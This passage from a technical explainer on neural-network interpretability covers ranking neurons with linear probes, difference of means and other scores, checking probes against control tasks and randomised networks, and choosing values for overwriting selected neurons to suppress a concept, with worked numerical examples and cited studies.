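3. Pool the neurons taken for all the labels and add any new ones to the end of the overall ranking.
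4. Increase p and repeat until it reaches 100.

Suppose three neurons have absolute weights of 6, 3 and 1 for "noun" and 1, 2 and 7 for "verb". At p = 50, neuron 1 covers 60 per cent of the noun weight and neuron 3 covers 70 per cent of the verb weight, so both enter the ranking. Neuron 2 joins them when p passes 60. Raising p gradually places each label's most important neurons early in the ranking, even if one label has much larger weights than another. For a single concept, the procedure sorts neurons by absolute weight, and p is only a cut-off.

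Dalvi and colleagues compared properties by how many neurons it took to reach 25 per cent of the total weight. Nouns, verbs and adjectives took several dozen neurons each, full stops took fewer than ten, and the names of months took only a couple. They also tested the ranking by setting activations to zero in the probe's input. With all the neurons, the probe for English parts of speech in the translation model was 93.5 per cent accurate. Keeping only the top 10 per cent of neurons reduced accuracy to 69.8 per cent, and keeping only the bottom 10 per cent reduced it to 15.8 per cent.

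This test is less informative than it looks because it uses the same probe that produced the ranking, and removing inputs with large weights is bound to change that probe's output more than removing inputs with small ones. Dalvi and colleagues therefore also trained new probes on the selected neurons. A new probe on the top 10 per cent reached 89.1 per cent accuracy, and one on the bottom 10 per cent still reached 80.6 per cent. The neurons with the smallest weights therefore contained much of the information, although the first probe made little use of it, and overwriting only the top-ranked neurons would have left that information in place. All these figures should be compared with a high baseline, since giving each word its most frequent part of speech is right 91.6 per cent of the time.

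The ranking depends on the strength of the penalties, which Dalvi and colleagues chose by hand. With both at 0.00001, accuracy fell only from 94.0 to 93.4 per cent, but at 0.01 it dropped to 46 per cent. Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, automated the choice by looking for the penalties that maximise

0.5 × (A_top − A_bottom) − 0.5 × (A_free − A_all)

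A_top and A_bottom are the probe's accuracies when it keeps only the top or bottom 20 per cent of neurons in the ranking. A_free is the accuracy of a probe with no penalty, and A_all is the accuracy of the penalised probe with all its neurons. The formula favours penalties that produce a large difference between A_top and A_bottom without making the probe much less accurate.

Durrani and colleagues also tested random sets of neurons and found that the ranking helped more for some properties than for others. In the language model BERT, where they treated the coordinates of the layers' output vectors as neurons, the top 20 per cent predicted parts of speech with 90 per cent accuracy, compared with only 28 per cent for a random 20 per cent. For a more complex grammatical label, which describes a word's role in the whole sentence, the top neurons reached 75 per cent and the random ones 71 per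 cent. The difference was small presumably because the information was spread so widely that almost any large group of neurons could predict the label.

### Why raw weights can mislead

Sorting by absolute weight has a further weakness, because a neuron's weight depends on the scale of its activations. Consider four neurons whose activations vary independently of one another within each set of examples. Suppose that each has a bell-shaped (normal) distribution with the same standard deviation whether or not the concept is present. With equal numbers of examples, the ideal probe weight for each neuron is then

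w = (mean with concept − mean without) / (standard deviation)²

| Neuron | Mean with concept | Mean without | Standard deviation | Difference of means | Ideal weight | Weight × standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 20 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |

Neuron 2 has 70 per cent of the total raw weight, so a cut-off of 25 per cent would select it alone. Yet neuron 1 separates the examples much better. Its two means are four standard deviations apart, compared with two for neuron 2. Neuron 2 has a large weight mainly because its activations vary so little that the probe must multiply them by a large number to use them.

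*Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer et al., 2022) proves the general rule for logistic regression without a penalty. Multiplying one neuron's activations by γ divides its best weight by γ and leaves the probe's predictions unchanged. Multiplying neuron 2's activations by 10 would reduce its weight from 20 to 2 and drop it to second place. In many networks, dividing the next layer's weights for that neuron by 10 would then keep the network's output the same. The ranking would still change, so it can't be measuring anything important about the network.

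Multiplying each weight by the neuron's standard deviation removes the effect of scale. This gives 4, 2, 0 and 1, which puts neuron 1 first, followed by 2, 4 and 3. In practice, analysts usually rescale every neuron before training so that its standard deviation across all the examples is 1. The standard deviation across all the examples is larger than the one in the table because it includes the difference between the two sets. Using it gives weights of about 8.9, 2.8, 0 and 1.1, which leaves the order unchanged. If the probe has a penalty, the rescaling has to come before training, because otherwise the penalty falls most heavily on neurons with small activations, which need large weights.

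The difference of means gives yet another ranking, with neurons 1 and 4 tied at 2. It ignores noise, so neuron 4 scores the same as neuron 1 even though neuron 4's two distributions overlap heavily. But it does measure how far overwriting will move a neuron on average. For inputs with the concept, overwriting neuron 4 with its concept-absent mean lowers its activation by an average of 2, while doing the same to neuron 2 lowers its activation by only 0.2. Whether the larger change has a larger effect depends on how strongly the later layers respond to each neuron, which can't be determined from activations alone.

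### Scoring neurons one at a time

If only the neurons in the example mattered, one could skip the joint probe and score each neuron separately. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite compare several ways to do this. One is to train a linear classifier on each neuron and use its accuracy as the score. Such a classifier simply predicts "present" on one side of a threshold. With the best thresholds, the classifiers for the four neurons would be right about 98, 84, 50 and 69 per cent of the time, which ranks the neurons in the same order as the rescaled weights.

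Another score measures how little the neuron's two activation distributions overlap:

score = 1 − ∫ min(f_P(a), f_N(a)) da

Here f_P and f_N are the estimated probability densities of the neuron's activation a on examples with and without the concept. The score is 1 if the curves don't overlap and 0 if they coincide, and the four neurons score about 0.95, 0.68, 0 and 0.38. When the curves cross only once, as here, the overlap score is twice the best accuracy minus 1, so the two methods agree. They can disagree for other shapes. The neuron that showed the limits of LEACE is always 0 without the concept and −1 or +1 equally often with it. Its overlap score is 1, but a single threshold achieves only 75 per cent accuracy. The overlap score requires estimating two whole curves from the examples, which is less reliable with small samples. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite nevertheless adopted it after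 it gave good results with fewer neurons in their overwriting tests.

*Psychological Concept Neurons* scores each MLP hidden unit by its average precision, following a method that Suau and colleagues introduced in 2020. The procedure sorts all the examples from the highest activation to the lowest. At each positive example, one calculates what fraction of the examples up to that point are positive, then averages these fractions. If the positives come first, second and fourth in a list of five, the average precision is

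(1/1 + 2/2 + 3/4) / 3 ≈ 0.92

The score uses only the order of a neuron's activations, so rescaling them has no effect. But only neurons that become more active when the concept is present score well. A neuron that reliably becomes inactive would score badly, although it may carry just as much information. The score also depends on the proportion of positive examples, so it is hard to compare across datasets where that proportion differs. This experiment ranked only 60 short statements for each of several hundred thousand hidden units, so some units probably scored well by chance.

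A more general measure of association is mutual information, the amount that knowing a neuron's activation reduces uncertainty about the label. Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, used it to look for neurons tied to medical diagnoses in TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables of data. A neuron here is one coordinate of a layer's output vector. They rank all N neurons by mutual information with a concept and calculate

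surprisal = −log(fraction of neurons that score at least as high)

They then divide a neuron's surprisal for one concept by the sum of its surprisals for all the concepts they tested. A share near 1 means the neuron is associated with that concept and hardly any other. This step is useful for suppression because a neuron can predict the target concept very well and still respond to many other things. The highest share they found was 0.73, for a neuron linked to congenital malformations, so even that neuron was not exclusive to one diagnosis.

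Scoring neurons separately is fast and treats copies fairly, since twins get the same score. Its weakness is that it overlooks neurons that are informative only in combination. Sparse probing is a compromise, which Gurnee and colleagues applied to language models in 2023. It looks for the most accurate probe that uses at most k neurons:

minimise the log loss, subject to no more than k of the weights being different from zero

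Among the four neurons, the best choice for k = 1 is neuron 1, with an accuracy of about 97.7 per cent, and the best choice for k = 2 is neurons 1 and 2, with about 98.7 per cent. Using all four gives 98.9 per cent. Unlike the L1 penalty, the limit on k doesn't depend on the scale of the activations. But the search takes a lot of computation. A layer with 4,096 neurons has more than 11 billion possible sets of three, so analysts either use specialised optimisation methods or shortlist the candidates first. Sparse probing may also select only one of a pair of twins, because adding the second doesn't improve accuracy.

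### Neurons that only cancel noise

Joint probes can make a more surprising mistake, which is to give a large weight to a neuron that contains no trace of the concept. Suppose that

a₁ = concept + noise and a₂ = noise

with the same noise in both neurons. A probe can recover the concept exactly by computing a₁ − a₂, so it gives the two neurons weights of equal size. Ranking by absolute weight would then place a₂ level with a₁. Overwriting a₂ with a constant would leave a₁, and the concept in it, untouched.

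The same thing happens when the noise cancels only in part. Let the concept add 1 to a₁, give the shared noise a variance of 1, and add some separate noise with a variance of 0.25 to a₂. For normally distributed activations, the ideal weights are

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the average activation vectors with and without the concept, and Σ is the covariance matrix within each set. For independent neurons this reduces to the formula in the previous example. Here the difference of means is (1, 0), while the weights are (5, −4). The probe is right about 87 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for a probe on a₁ alone.

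A fall in the probe's accuracy can also wrongly suggest that an edit has partly removed the concept. Overwriting a₂ with its mean lowers accuracy from 87 to 69 per cent, but it removes nothing from a₁ and only stops the probe from correcting for noise. Later layers may also use a₂ to correct for noise, in which case the edit would make the concept harder for them to read but would not eliminate it. Overwriting a₁ would eliminate the concept completely, since a₂ carries only noise.

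A probe can also give no weight to a neuron that carries the concept, which is just as important for suppression. Suppose a third neuron contains a noisy copy of a₁, so that a₃ = a₁ + extra noise. The copy adds no information to a₁, so its ideal weight in a probe on those two neurons is exactly zero. Yet its average activation changes with the concept as much as a₁'s does. An analyst who relied on the weights would overwrite a₁ but leave a₃, from which the concept can still be read.

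Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, pointed out that such weights are hard to interpret in brain research. They give the example of a surgeon who needs to know where a function originates to decide where to remove tissue, which is similar to choosing neurons to overwrite. To address the problem, they convert the weights into a pattern by calculating each input's covariance with the probe's output. In the two-neuron example, multiplying the weights (5, −4) by the covariance matrix gives (1, 0), where the zero belongs to the noise neuron.

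Pahde and colleagues apply the same idea to concept directions in image classifiers. For a yes-or-no concept, the pattern is the difference between the average activation vectors for images with and without the concept, so finding it requires no trained probe. To test this, they added timestamps to some images in a skin lesion dataset and trained a classifier on it. In the example they show, the filters with the largest values in the difference of means responded to the timestamps, while several with large probe weights responded to other things.

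They also used pairs of pictures with and without an added feature to find the concept's true direction, and compared both methods' directions with it. The difference of means was closer at every layer of the classifier they examined in detail, though the probe separated the two sets better. Rescaling the activations improved the probe's direction, but the difference of means was still closer. The comparison somewhat favours the difference of means, since the direction found from such pairs is also a difference in activations.

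*Probing the Probes* reports that probe weights and differences of means were surprisingly similar for its 148 objects. The difference of means also doesn't correct for misleading examples. If cars nearly always appear on roads, neurons that respond to roads will have different averages in the two sets, regardless of noise. The difference of means is therefore better at excluding neurons unrelated to the labels than neurons that respond to something correlated with the labels.

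### Where to cut the list

Selecting neurons from a ranking requires a cut-off, and the simplest is a fixed number or percentage. *Psychological Concept Neurons* uses the top 1,000 hidden units to see where in the model they lie, the top 10 per cent to measure how much the sets for different traits overlap, and the top 30 per cent for interventions. However, concepts may not all occupy the same number of neurons, and the results from Dalvi and colleagues suggest large differences.

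A statistical test can in principle separate real associations from chance. Knauer and Rodner combine a test of each neuron's rank with a test of its share, then correct for the number of neurons and concepts. The rank test has no power. The best of N neurons always has a p-value of at least 1/N, and the correction multiplies this by more than N, so the result can never be significant. They acknowledge that the outcome effectively depends on the share alone. Their best neurons reached significance in two of the four medical prediction tasks.

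Durrani and colleagues instead look for the smallest set of neurons that is nearly as informative as the whole network. They add neurons from the top of the ranking, 1 per cent at a time, and train a new probe at each step until its accuracy is within half a percentage point of the full probe's. This took 400 of BERT's 9,984 neurons for parts of speech and 1,500 for the more complex grammatical label. Allowing a gap of two points reduced these numbers to 250 and 698.

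That rule works for reading a concept with few neurons, but it selects too few for suppression, because the neurons it leaves out can also carry the concept. In the four-neuron example, neuron 1 alone comes within two points of the full probe, so the looser version of the rule would select only that neuron. If the analyst then overwrote neuron 1, a new probe on the remaining neurons would still be right about 87 per cent of the time. Overwriting neurons 1 and 2 would bring this down to 69 per cent, and the analyst would have to overwrite neuron 4 as well to reduce the probe to guessing.

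De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite choose the score threshold by its effect on the network. They hold back a fifth of their examples, start with a high threshold, and lower it gradually, overwriting the selected neurons each time and checking whether the output changes as it should. They stop once 15 additional neurons have brought no improvement. If the threshold is too high, the network's output tends to stay the same, and if it is too low, the edit starts to include neurons that don't carry the concept. This is the only one of these rules that tests neurons in the way the analyst will use them. It requires knowing what the network should output once the concept is gone, and de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite found no popular benchmark that provides this.

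## Whether the selected neurons are the ones the network uses

A probe's weights describe how an outside classifier can best read a concept from a layer, but the network's later layers may read the concept from other neurons or not use it at all. Suppose two neurons both average 1 on striped photographs and 0 on the rest, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 1. If they vary independently within each set, the ideal probe weights are 4 and 1, and the first neuron still ranks higher after rescaling. Suppose also that the next layer computes the "zebra" score as 3 times the second neuron's activation plus terms that involve neither neuron. Overwriting the first neuron with 0 then leaves the score unchanged, while overwriting the second with 0 lowers the score for striped photographs by 3 on average.

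Only an intervention can show whether the network uses the selected neurons. But it makes sense to check the probe first, because its accuracy may have little to do with the concept or even with the trained network.

### How much a probe can memorise

A probe on a language model can sometimes recognise individual words from their activations and memorise a label for each one. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure this by training a second probe on random labels. For parts of speech, they assign each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random, and the word keeps that tag wherever it occurs. "Dog" might always count as an adverb. The network cannot have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them. The control-task gap is

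gap = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

Hewitt and Liang call this "selectivity", which has a different meaning in work on suppression.

Suppose there are two equally common labels, and 90 of the 100 words in a test set also occurred in training. A probe that has memorised every training word gets those 90 right on the control task and guesses about half of the other ten correctly, scoring about 95. If it scores 97 on the real labels, the gap is only about 2, and the 97 is weak evidence about the network. A probe that scores 94 on the real labels and 60 on the control task's random labels is less accurate, but its gap of 34 is much better evidence that the activations encode parts of speech.

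Hewitt and Liang found a similar contrast in ELMo, an early recurrent language model. A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on real tags and 71.2 per cent on random tags, a gap of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, a gap of 4.5 points, so the extra layer added almost no accuracy on real tags but a lot of memorisation. This is a good reason to select neurons with linear probes, though their score on random tags shows that they memorise too.

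The gap can also grow when a probe uses fewer neurons. For parts of speech in BERT, Durrani and colleagues found a gap of 14.5 points with all the neurons and 31.7 points with 400 selected neurons, which gave nearly the same accuracy. They take this as support for their selection, but a probe with 4 per cent of the inputs has far fewer weights for memorising, so 400 random neurons might also have produced some of the increase.

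*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for not resembling language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label, so pure memorisation is the best strategy. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that uses a prompt instead of a separate classifier. The method scored 74.5 per cent on random tags, which would make it the worst of those compared, but another test in the same paper suggested the opposite. A network's activations encode which word is present, so good performance on random labels need not come from the probe alone. A small gap between accuracy on real and random labels is therefore a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't prove that the concept is missing.

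For concepts other than grammar, the random labels should depend on whatever the probe might be exploiting. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will produce the right answer when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the real probes scored higher than the controls by an average of 0.28 in one language model and 0.26 in another. Similarly, if photographs of stripes came from several websites, an analyst could give each website a random label and see how well a probe learns to recognise the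 source.

### Findings in random networks

Another check keeps the real labels and randomises the network's weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-imaging experiment in which researchers showed a dead salmon photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found apparent responses in the salmon's brain because the researchers had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. Ranking neurons carries the same risk, since about 500 of 10,000 neurons unrelated to a concept will pass a test at the 5 per cent level by chance.

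Correcting for multiple tests solves only part of the problem, since a random network also passes on real information about its input. The paper's remedy is to train the same kind of probe on B randomised copies of the network and calculate

p = (1 + number of copies whose probes do at least as well) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 copies match the trained network, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty copies are enough to bring p below 0.05, but only if none of them matches the trained network.

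This is a much harder test than beating random guessing. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer of BERT, but the researchers could not statistically distinguish them at any layer from probes on 100 randomised copies. Probes for parts of speech passed only in the middle layers. The researchers also predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small language model, Pythia-160M. The word vectors at the model's input explained about 45 per cent of the variation, and probes could still explain 38 per cent after the last of a series of random layers. The trained model did clearly better than that by its final layers.

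This test shows whether training made the concept easier to read from the neurons. If it didn't, the neurons with the largest weights may only carry information about the words in the input. A network that fails the test may still use the concept. A word like "wonderful" remains recognisable even after random layers, and the trained network may well use it.

*Dead Salmons* lists several comparisons that take less work, including shuffled labels and random rotations of a layer's activations. Rotation is especially relevant to neuron selection, and Bau and colleagues used it to test filters as concept detectors. If the best 20 coordinates after rotation predict the concept as well as the best 20 neurons did before, the concept isn't concentrated in individual neurons, and we have little reason to expect a clean result from overwriting those 20.

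### Accurate probes for the wrong concept

A probe can pass both checks and still detect something other than the intended concept. Roads are real features of photographs, and a trained network encodes them, so a "car" probe can rely on roads without memorising or reading noise. *Probing the Probes* compared ordinary probes with the ones trained only on false positives, which had never been shown the object. The weight vectors of the two kinds of probe had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Probes for sinks and toilets had a similarity of only 0.44, even though these objects often appear in the same rooms.

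The researchers then replaced the backgrounds of the test photographs with random images that did not contain the object. The ordinary probes' accuracy fell from 82.9 to 55.1 per cent, close to guessing. Part of this drop may have occurred because the network has trouble with such odd composites. But the accuracy of probes trained to match the objects' outlines fell only from 63.3 to 59.0 per cent on the same images, so much of the ordinary probes' drop must come from their reliance on backgrounds.

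*Probing the Probes* recommends testing probes on images with swapped backgrounds and mapping which parts of an image contribute to a probe's score. To improve the probes, it suggests pooling each filter's output over the image, training on outlines of the concept where available, and collecting more examples. Outlines only suit concepts that can be located in the image, and probes trained on them have their own bias. The outline-trained probe for cars relied more on shiny metal, while the ordinary one relied more on wheels and roads. None of the methods produced a probe that fully matched its concept.

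The difference of means also does not correct for such cues, and it was only 53.5 per cent accurate on photographs with swapped backgrounds. More data improved the ordinary probes but not the difference of means, probably because a few photographs of cars without roads hardly change an average.

### Good classifiers with bad rankings

Even when the probe detects the right concept, its accuracy is a poor measure of how well it ranks neurons. The usual test measures a probe's accuracy using only the k highest-ranked neurons. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) point out that the result depends on the classifier as well as on the neurons. To separate the two effects in M-BERT and XLM-R, two multilingual language models, they trained classifiers to predict grammatical attributes of words such as tense, number and gender. They covered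 9 languages, 13 attributes and 3 layers, which gave 156 configurations per model because not every language has every attribute. A neuron here is one of the 768 coordinates of a layer's output vector.

Antverg and Belinkov compared three ways of ranking neurons. The first sorts neurons by their average absolute weight in a linear probe. The second uses a Gaussian probe, which assumes that activations follow bell curves, and repeatedly adds the neuron that most improves the probe's performance. The third needs no probe and sorts neurons by the difference between their mean activations for two labels, summed over all pairs of labels. The researchers tested both probes with each ranking, its reverse, and a random order.

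In almost half of the configurations, as one would hope, the proper rankings beat the random order and the random order beat the reversed rankings, whichever classifier used them. In the rest, the choice of classifier could matter more than the choice of neurons. Sometimes the Gaussian classifier was more accurate with random or even bottom-ranked neurons than the linear classifier was with its own top neurons. In other configurations, the linear classifier had the same advantage over the Gaussian one.

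Memorisation helps to explain the Gaussian classifier's successes. With large enough sets of neurons, it memorised more than the linear classifier in every configuration, as its smaller control-task gap shows. It failed where few informative neurons had activations that followed a bell curve, and it was sometimes less accurate than always guessing the most common label.

A fair comparison of rankings has to use the same classifier for every ranking. When Antverg and Belinkov did this, the linear classifier performed better with the Gaussian ranking than with its own for small sets of neurons, but better with its own for large sets. The difference-of-means ranking usually did worse than both, so an analyst whose goal was to read the concept would have little reason to choose it.

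### Encoded and used information

The order changed when Antverg and Belinkov intervened in the model. They changed the top k neurons at every word that had the attribute, ran the remaining layers, and looked at which word the model produced in that position. They had not hidden any words, so without an intervention the model should normally reproduce its input. To turn a present-tense verb into a past-tense one, for example, they set

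a′ⱼ = aⱼ + αⱼ(mean of neuron j for past − mean of neuron j for present)

The multiplier αⱼ starts at 8 for the highest-ranked neuron and shrinks towards 0 further down the ranking. A change counts as a success if the new word keeps the same lemma (dictionary form) but has a different value of the attribute. If the attribute is tense, changing "makes" to "made" is a success, but changing it to "prepared" is not. Antverg and Belinkov increased k until the success rate levelled off. They needed software to analyse the model's output, which limited this part to English, Spanish and French.

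The table gives some of the results for M-BERT, with the number of neurons changed in brackets.

| Attribute and layer | Linear probe | Gaussian probe | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense, layer 12 | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
| English number, layer 12 | 11% (130) | 4% (60) | 17% (110) |
| Spanish number, layer 12 | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
| Spanish gender, layer 2 | 29% (50) | 25% (80) | 37% (50) |
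| French number, layer 12 | 7% (110) | 11% (150) | 33% (120) |

In M-BERT, the difference of means had the highest success rate in 19 of the 24 combinations of attribute and layer, and the linear probe had the highest in the other 5. In XLM-R, the difference of means led in 11, the linear probe led in 8, and the two tied in 5. The Gaussian ranking never led in either model, although it had been the best at finding small sets of neurons from which to read an attribute.

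The information a network encodes overlaps with the information it uses. On average, two random sets of 100 neurons from 768 would share 13, and three sets would share fewer than 2. The top 100 neurons from the three rankings overlapped more than that in every configuration. Changing neurons from the bottom of a ranking had almost no effect on the output, so even the weaker rankings were much better than no ranking.

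Ranking neurons by the difference of means also caused more unintended changes. Changing the top 50 neurons for Spanish gender in layer 2 altered 49 per cent of the words. As intended, 37 per cent of the words changed gender and kept their lemma, but the other 12 per cent lost their lemma or kept their gender. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that this ranking tends to find neurons that the model uses, including some it uses for other attributes.

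These results may not apply to suppression. The intervention changes each neuron in proportion to its difference of means, so ranking by that difference automatically selects the neurons it changes most. It also probably pushes neurons far outside their normal range. If a neuron averages 0.1 for the present tense and 0.4 for the past, a multiplier of 8 moves it from 0.1 to 2.5. Later layers may respond to such a value even if they don't use that neuron in ordinary text. When Antverg and Belinkov set neurons to zero instead, they could remove about 400 from layer 2 with no effect on the output. The rankings no longer differed clearly, and in some configurations the reversed order did better. The advantage of the difference of means may depend on the kind of intervention.

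Other experiments also support the distinction between encoded and used information. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) recounts that Elazar and colleagues had already found, using amnesic probing, that a probe's accuracy need not reflect how much a task depends on a property. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports mismatches in both directions in image models that count objects. In the last layer, probes could read the count accurately at the objects' positions, but replacing the activations there no longer affected the answer, so an analyst who chose the layer by probe accuracy would have intervened too late. In the middle layers, replacing the activations changed the answer even though probes could read little about the count.

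Palit and colleagues found an even sharper separation for toxicity in Gemma 2 2B. Instead of neurons, they removed features of a transcoder, a sparse substitute for the model's MLP blocks. Removing features that contributed only to the probe's score cut that score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next word. Removing features that contributed only to the next word changed it every time and left the score at 101.8. The design makes a clean split likely because the two groups exclude features that contributed to both. Removing those shared features reduced the score to 36.5 and changed the next word in 38 per cent of cases. The test would also miss any effect the concept has on what the model writes several words later.

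Interventions can be misleading too, particularly when they change one neuron at a time. Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, studied how five language models copy a domain name or IP address from a prompt. They treated each dimension of an attention head's output as a neuron. They ranked these neurons first by how much setting each one to zero reduced the probability of the right answer, and then by how much its activation revealed about the type of prompt. The two rankings agreed on the top neuron in only one of the five models. Kadir and colleagues suggest that several neurons carry the same information, so losing any one of them has little effect.

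*Dead Salmons* illustrates the problem using a network with two internal neurons, A and B. Both copy the same input, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. When the input is 1, setting A to 0 doesn't change the output, because B is still 1. The same is true of B, so testing each neuron separately would suggest that the network uses neither. Setting both to 0 does change the output, and so does setting A to 1 when the input is 0. A neuron that has no effect when overwritten alone may therefore still belong in the set.

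### When a probe is a sound selector

A linear probe is a reasonable way to shortlist neurons if it still works when the usual cues are absent and does much better on real labels than on suitable random ones. The shortlist should also stay much the same when the probe is trained on a different half of the examples. Otherwise, the ranking reflects the sample more than the network. Comparing the probe's ranking with one based on the difference of means takes little extra work and can reveal neurons that only cancel noise, as well as redundant copies that the probe missed. Neither ranking is always better, and the linear probe had the highest success rate for English tense at all three layers of M-BERT.

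The shortlist then needs a test on the network's own output, using inputs not used in the selection and the replacement values the analyst intends to use. It is best to overwrite the neurons as a group, as the two-neuron network illustrates. A change in the output is evidence that the network uses something in the group, though it may also reflect general damage.

If overwriting the selected neurons changes nothing, the group may be too small. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) used an L1 penalty to select, from 9,216 neurons, between 53 and 92 that helped distinguish human-written from machine-written text. Copying activations from other texts into these neurons flipped "human" predictions 10 to 16 times as often as copying them into random neurons. But overwriting the selected neurons with their means did not stop a probe on all the neurons from working,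 because thousands of others carried related information. An analyst should therefore add more candidates and test again before deciding that the network does not use the concept.

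## Overwriting the selected neurons

After choosing the concept neurons, an analyst must decide what value vⱼ to write into each neuron j. The result depends heavily on this choice. Antverg and Belinkov changed the gender of 37 per cent of Spanish words by shifting the values of 50 neurons, but setting the same neurons to zero never changed a word's gender and altered only 1 per cent of words in any way.

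The four-neuron example shows how this can happen. Take an input whose activations equal the concept-present means, (2, 1, 0.5, 3). The ideal probe has weights (8, 20, 0, 0.5) and a bias of −27. Its log-odds, the number that the sigmoid turns into a probability, are 16 + 20 + 0 + 1.5 − 27 = 10.5, so the probe is almost certain that the concept is present. Suppose that the later layers use only neurons 1 and 4, and that the network's output is

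y = a₁ + 0.5a₄

For this input, y is 3.5. For an input at the concept-absent means, (0, 0.8, 0.5, 1), y is 0.5.

An analyst who ranked neurons by raw weight would overwrite neuron 2 first. Setting it to zero lowers the log-odds to −9.5, so the probe gives the concept almost no probability of being present, but y stays at 3.5. Writing the concept-absent means, 0 and 1, into neurons 1 and 4 brings y to 0.5, exactly its value without the concept. This lowers the log-odds only to −6.5, so an analyst who judged the two edits by the probe would prefer the edit that leaves y unchanged.

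### Choosing a constant

The simplest edit is to overwrite a neuron with the same constant for every input. The table shows the results of using four common choices of constant for neurons 1 and 4 in the example. The ideal result is 0.5.

| Value written | Formula for vⱼ | Neurons 1 and 4 | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| Overall mean | mean of aⱼ over P and N together | 1 and 2 | 2 |
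| Concept-absent mean | mean of aⱼ over N | 0 and 1 | 0.5 |
| Low quantile | value that aⱼ falls below on 1 per cent of N | −1.2 and −3.7 | −3.0 |

Writing zero assumes that zero means "nothing detected". This is reasonable for a neuron that outputs exactly zero on most inputs. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value for other neurons. Neuron 2 averages 0.8 without the concept, with a standard deviation of 0.1, so zero is eight standard deviations below that average. This is why zeroing it affected the probe so much. Writing its concept-absent mean instead would have lowered the log-odds only from 10.5 to 6.5.

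Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement value can do damage. It deletes the information about the input that the old activation carried to later layers, and it may also insert false information, which they call spoofing. The new value may make the network process the input as if it were a different one, or it may conflict with the remaining activations in a way that never occurred in training. To separate the two effects, they searched for the constant that changed the model's predictions least and attributed any extra damage from other values to spoofing.

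They tested this on GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For the median component, overwriting with the best constant did 11 per cent as much damage as overwriting with zero, and 33 per cent as much as overwriting with the mean. So when a component was set to zero, most of its apparent importance came from the choice of zero. However, the components were whole attention heads and MLP blocks, and overwriting a single neuron probably does less harm.

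Zero is sometimes the better choice. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) reports that in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, zeroing filters did significantly less damage than overwriting them with their means. This may be because many filters in such networks are inactive most of the time, so a mean adds a faint signal where there is normally none. Overwriting more neurons can also do more damage. In one of the settings in *RACE* (2026), which zeroes neurons in language models, text generation deteriorated severely once the edit reached ten neurons per layer.

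The overall mean keeps a neuron closer to its usual range, but in the example it leaves half of the concept in place, because half of the averaged inputs have the concept. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that writing a mean deletes whatever varies across the averaged inputs and preserves whatever they share. A mean taken over only striped photographs would therefore write stripes into every picture. Li and Janson's method has the same problem, since the least disruptive constant for striped photographs probably preserves the stripes. To use the method for suppression, one would have to search for the constant on photographs without stripes.

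The concept-absent mean avoids this problem, but using it assumes that the activations on N are what the network would compute if only the concept were missing. If the photographs without stripes are also darker, the edit will also make the network process every picture as if it were slightly darker. The median is often safer than the mean when activations are skewed. Suppose a neuron outputs 0 on 90 per cent of the inputs in N and 10 on the rest. Its mean is 1, a value it never takes, while its median is 0. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) proposes the mode, the most common value, because many neurons' activations have one prominent peak.

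Even if each value is typical of its own neuron, the combination may be impossible. Suppose that on every input without the concept, one of two neurons has activation 1 and the other has activation 0. If each is active half the time, their means are (0.5, 0.5), a pair that never occurs on these inputs. Resampling avoids this problem by copying the activations of all the selected neurons from one real input. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) calls it probably the most principled method for this reason. But the copied activations also carry other information from that input, so the analyst has to repeat the edit with activations from many inputs and average the effects.

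Setting neurons to a low quantile pushes them to the bottom of their range. This may compensate for concept neurons that the analyst missed, but in the example it overshoots, taking y from 3.5 to −3.0 when the correct value is 0.5. In later layers, such a value could act as strong evidence for something else.

Overwriting a neuron with any constant also erases variation unrelated to the concept. For example, neuron 4 may be at 3, one standard deviation above its concept-absent mean, on an input without the concept. Overwriting it with 1 then lowers y by 1, even though there was nothing to suppress.

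### Computing the value from a probe

Instead of a fixed constant, one can compute a new value for each input by asking what would change a probe's answer. Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, start from the original activation vector z and repeatedly apply

z ← z − η∇L(z)

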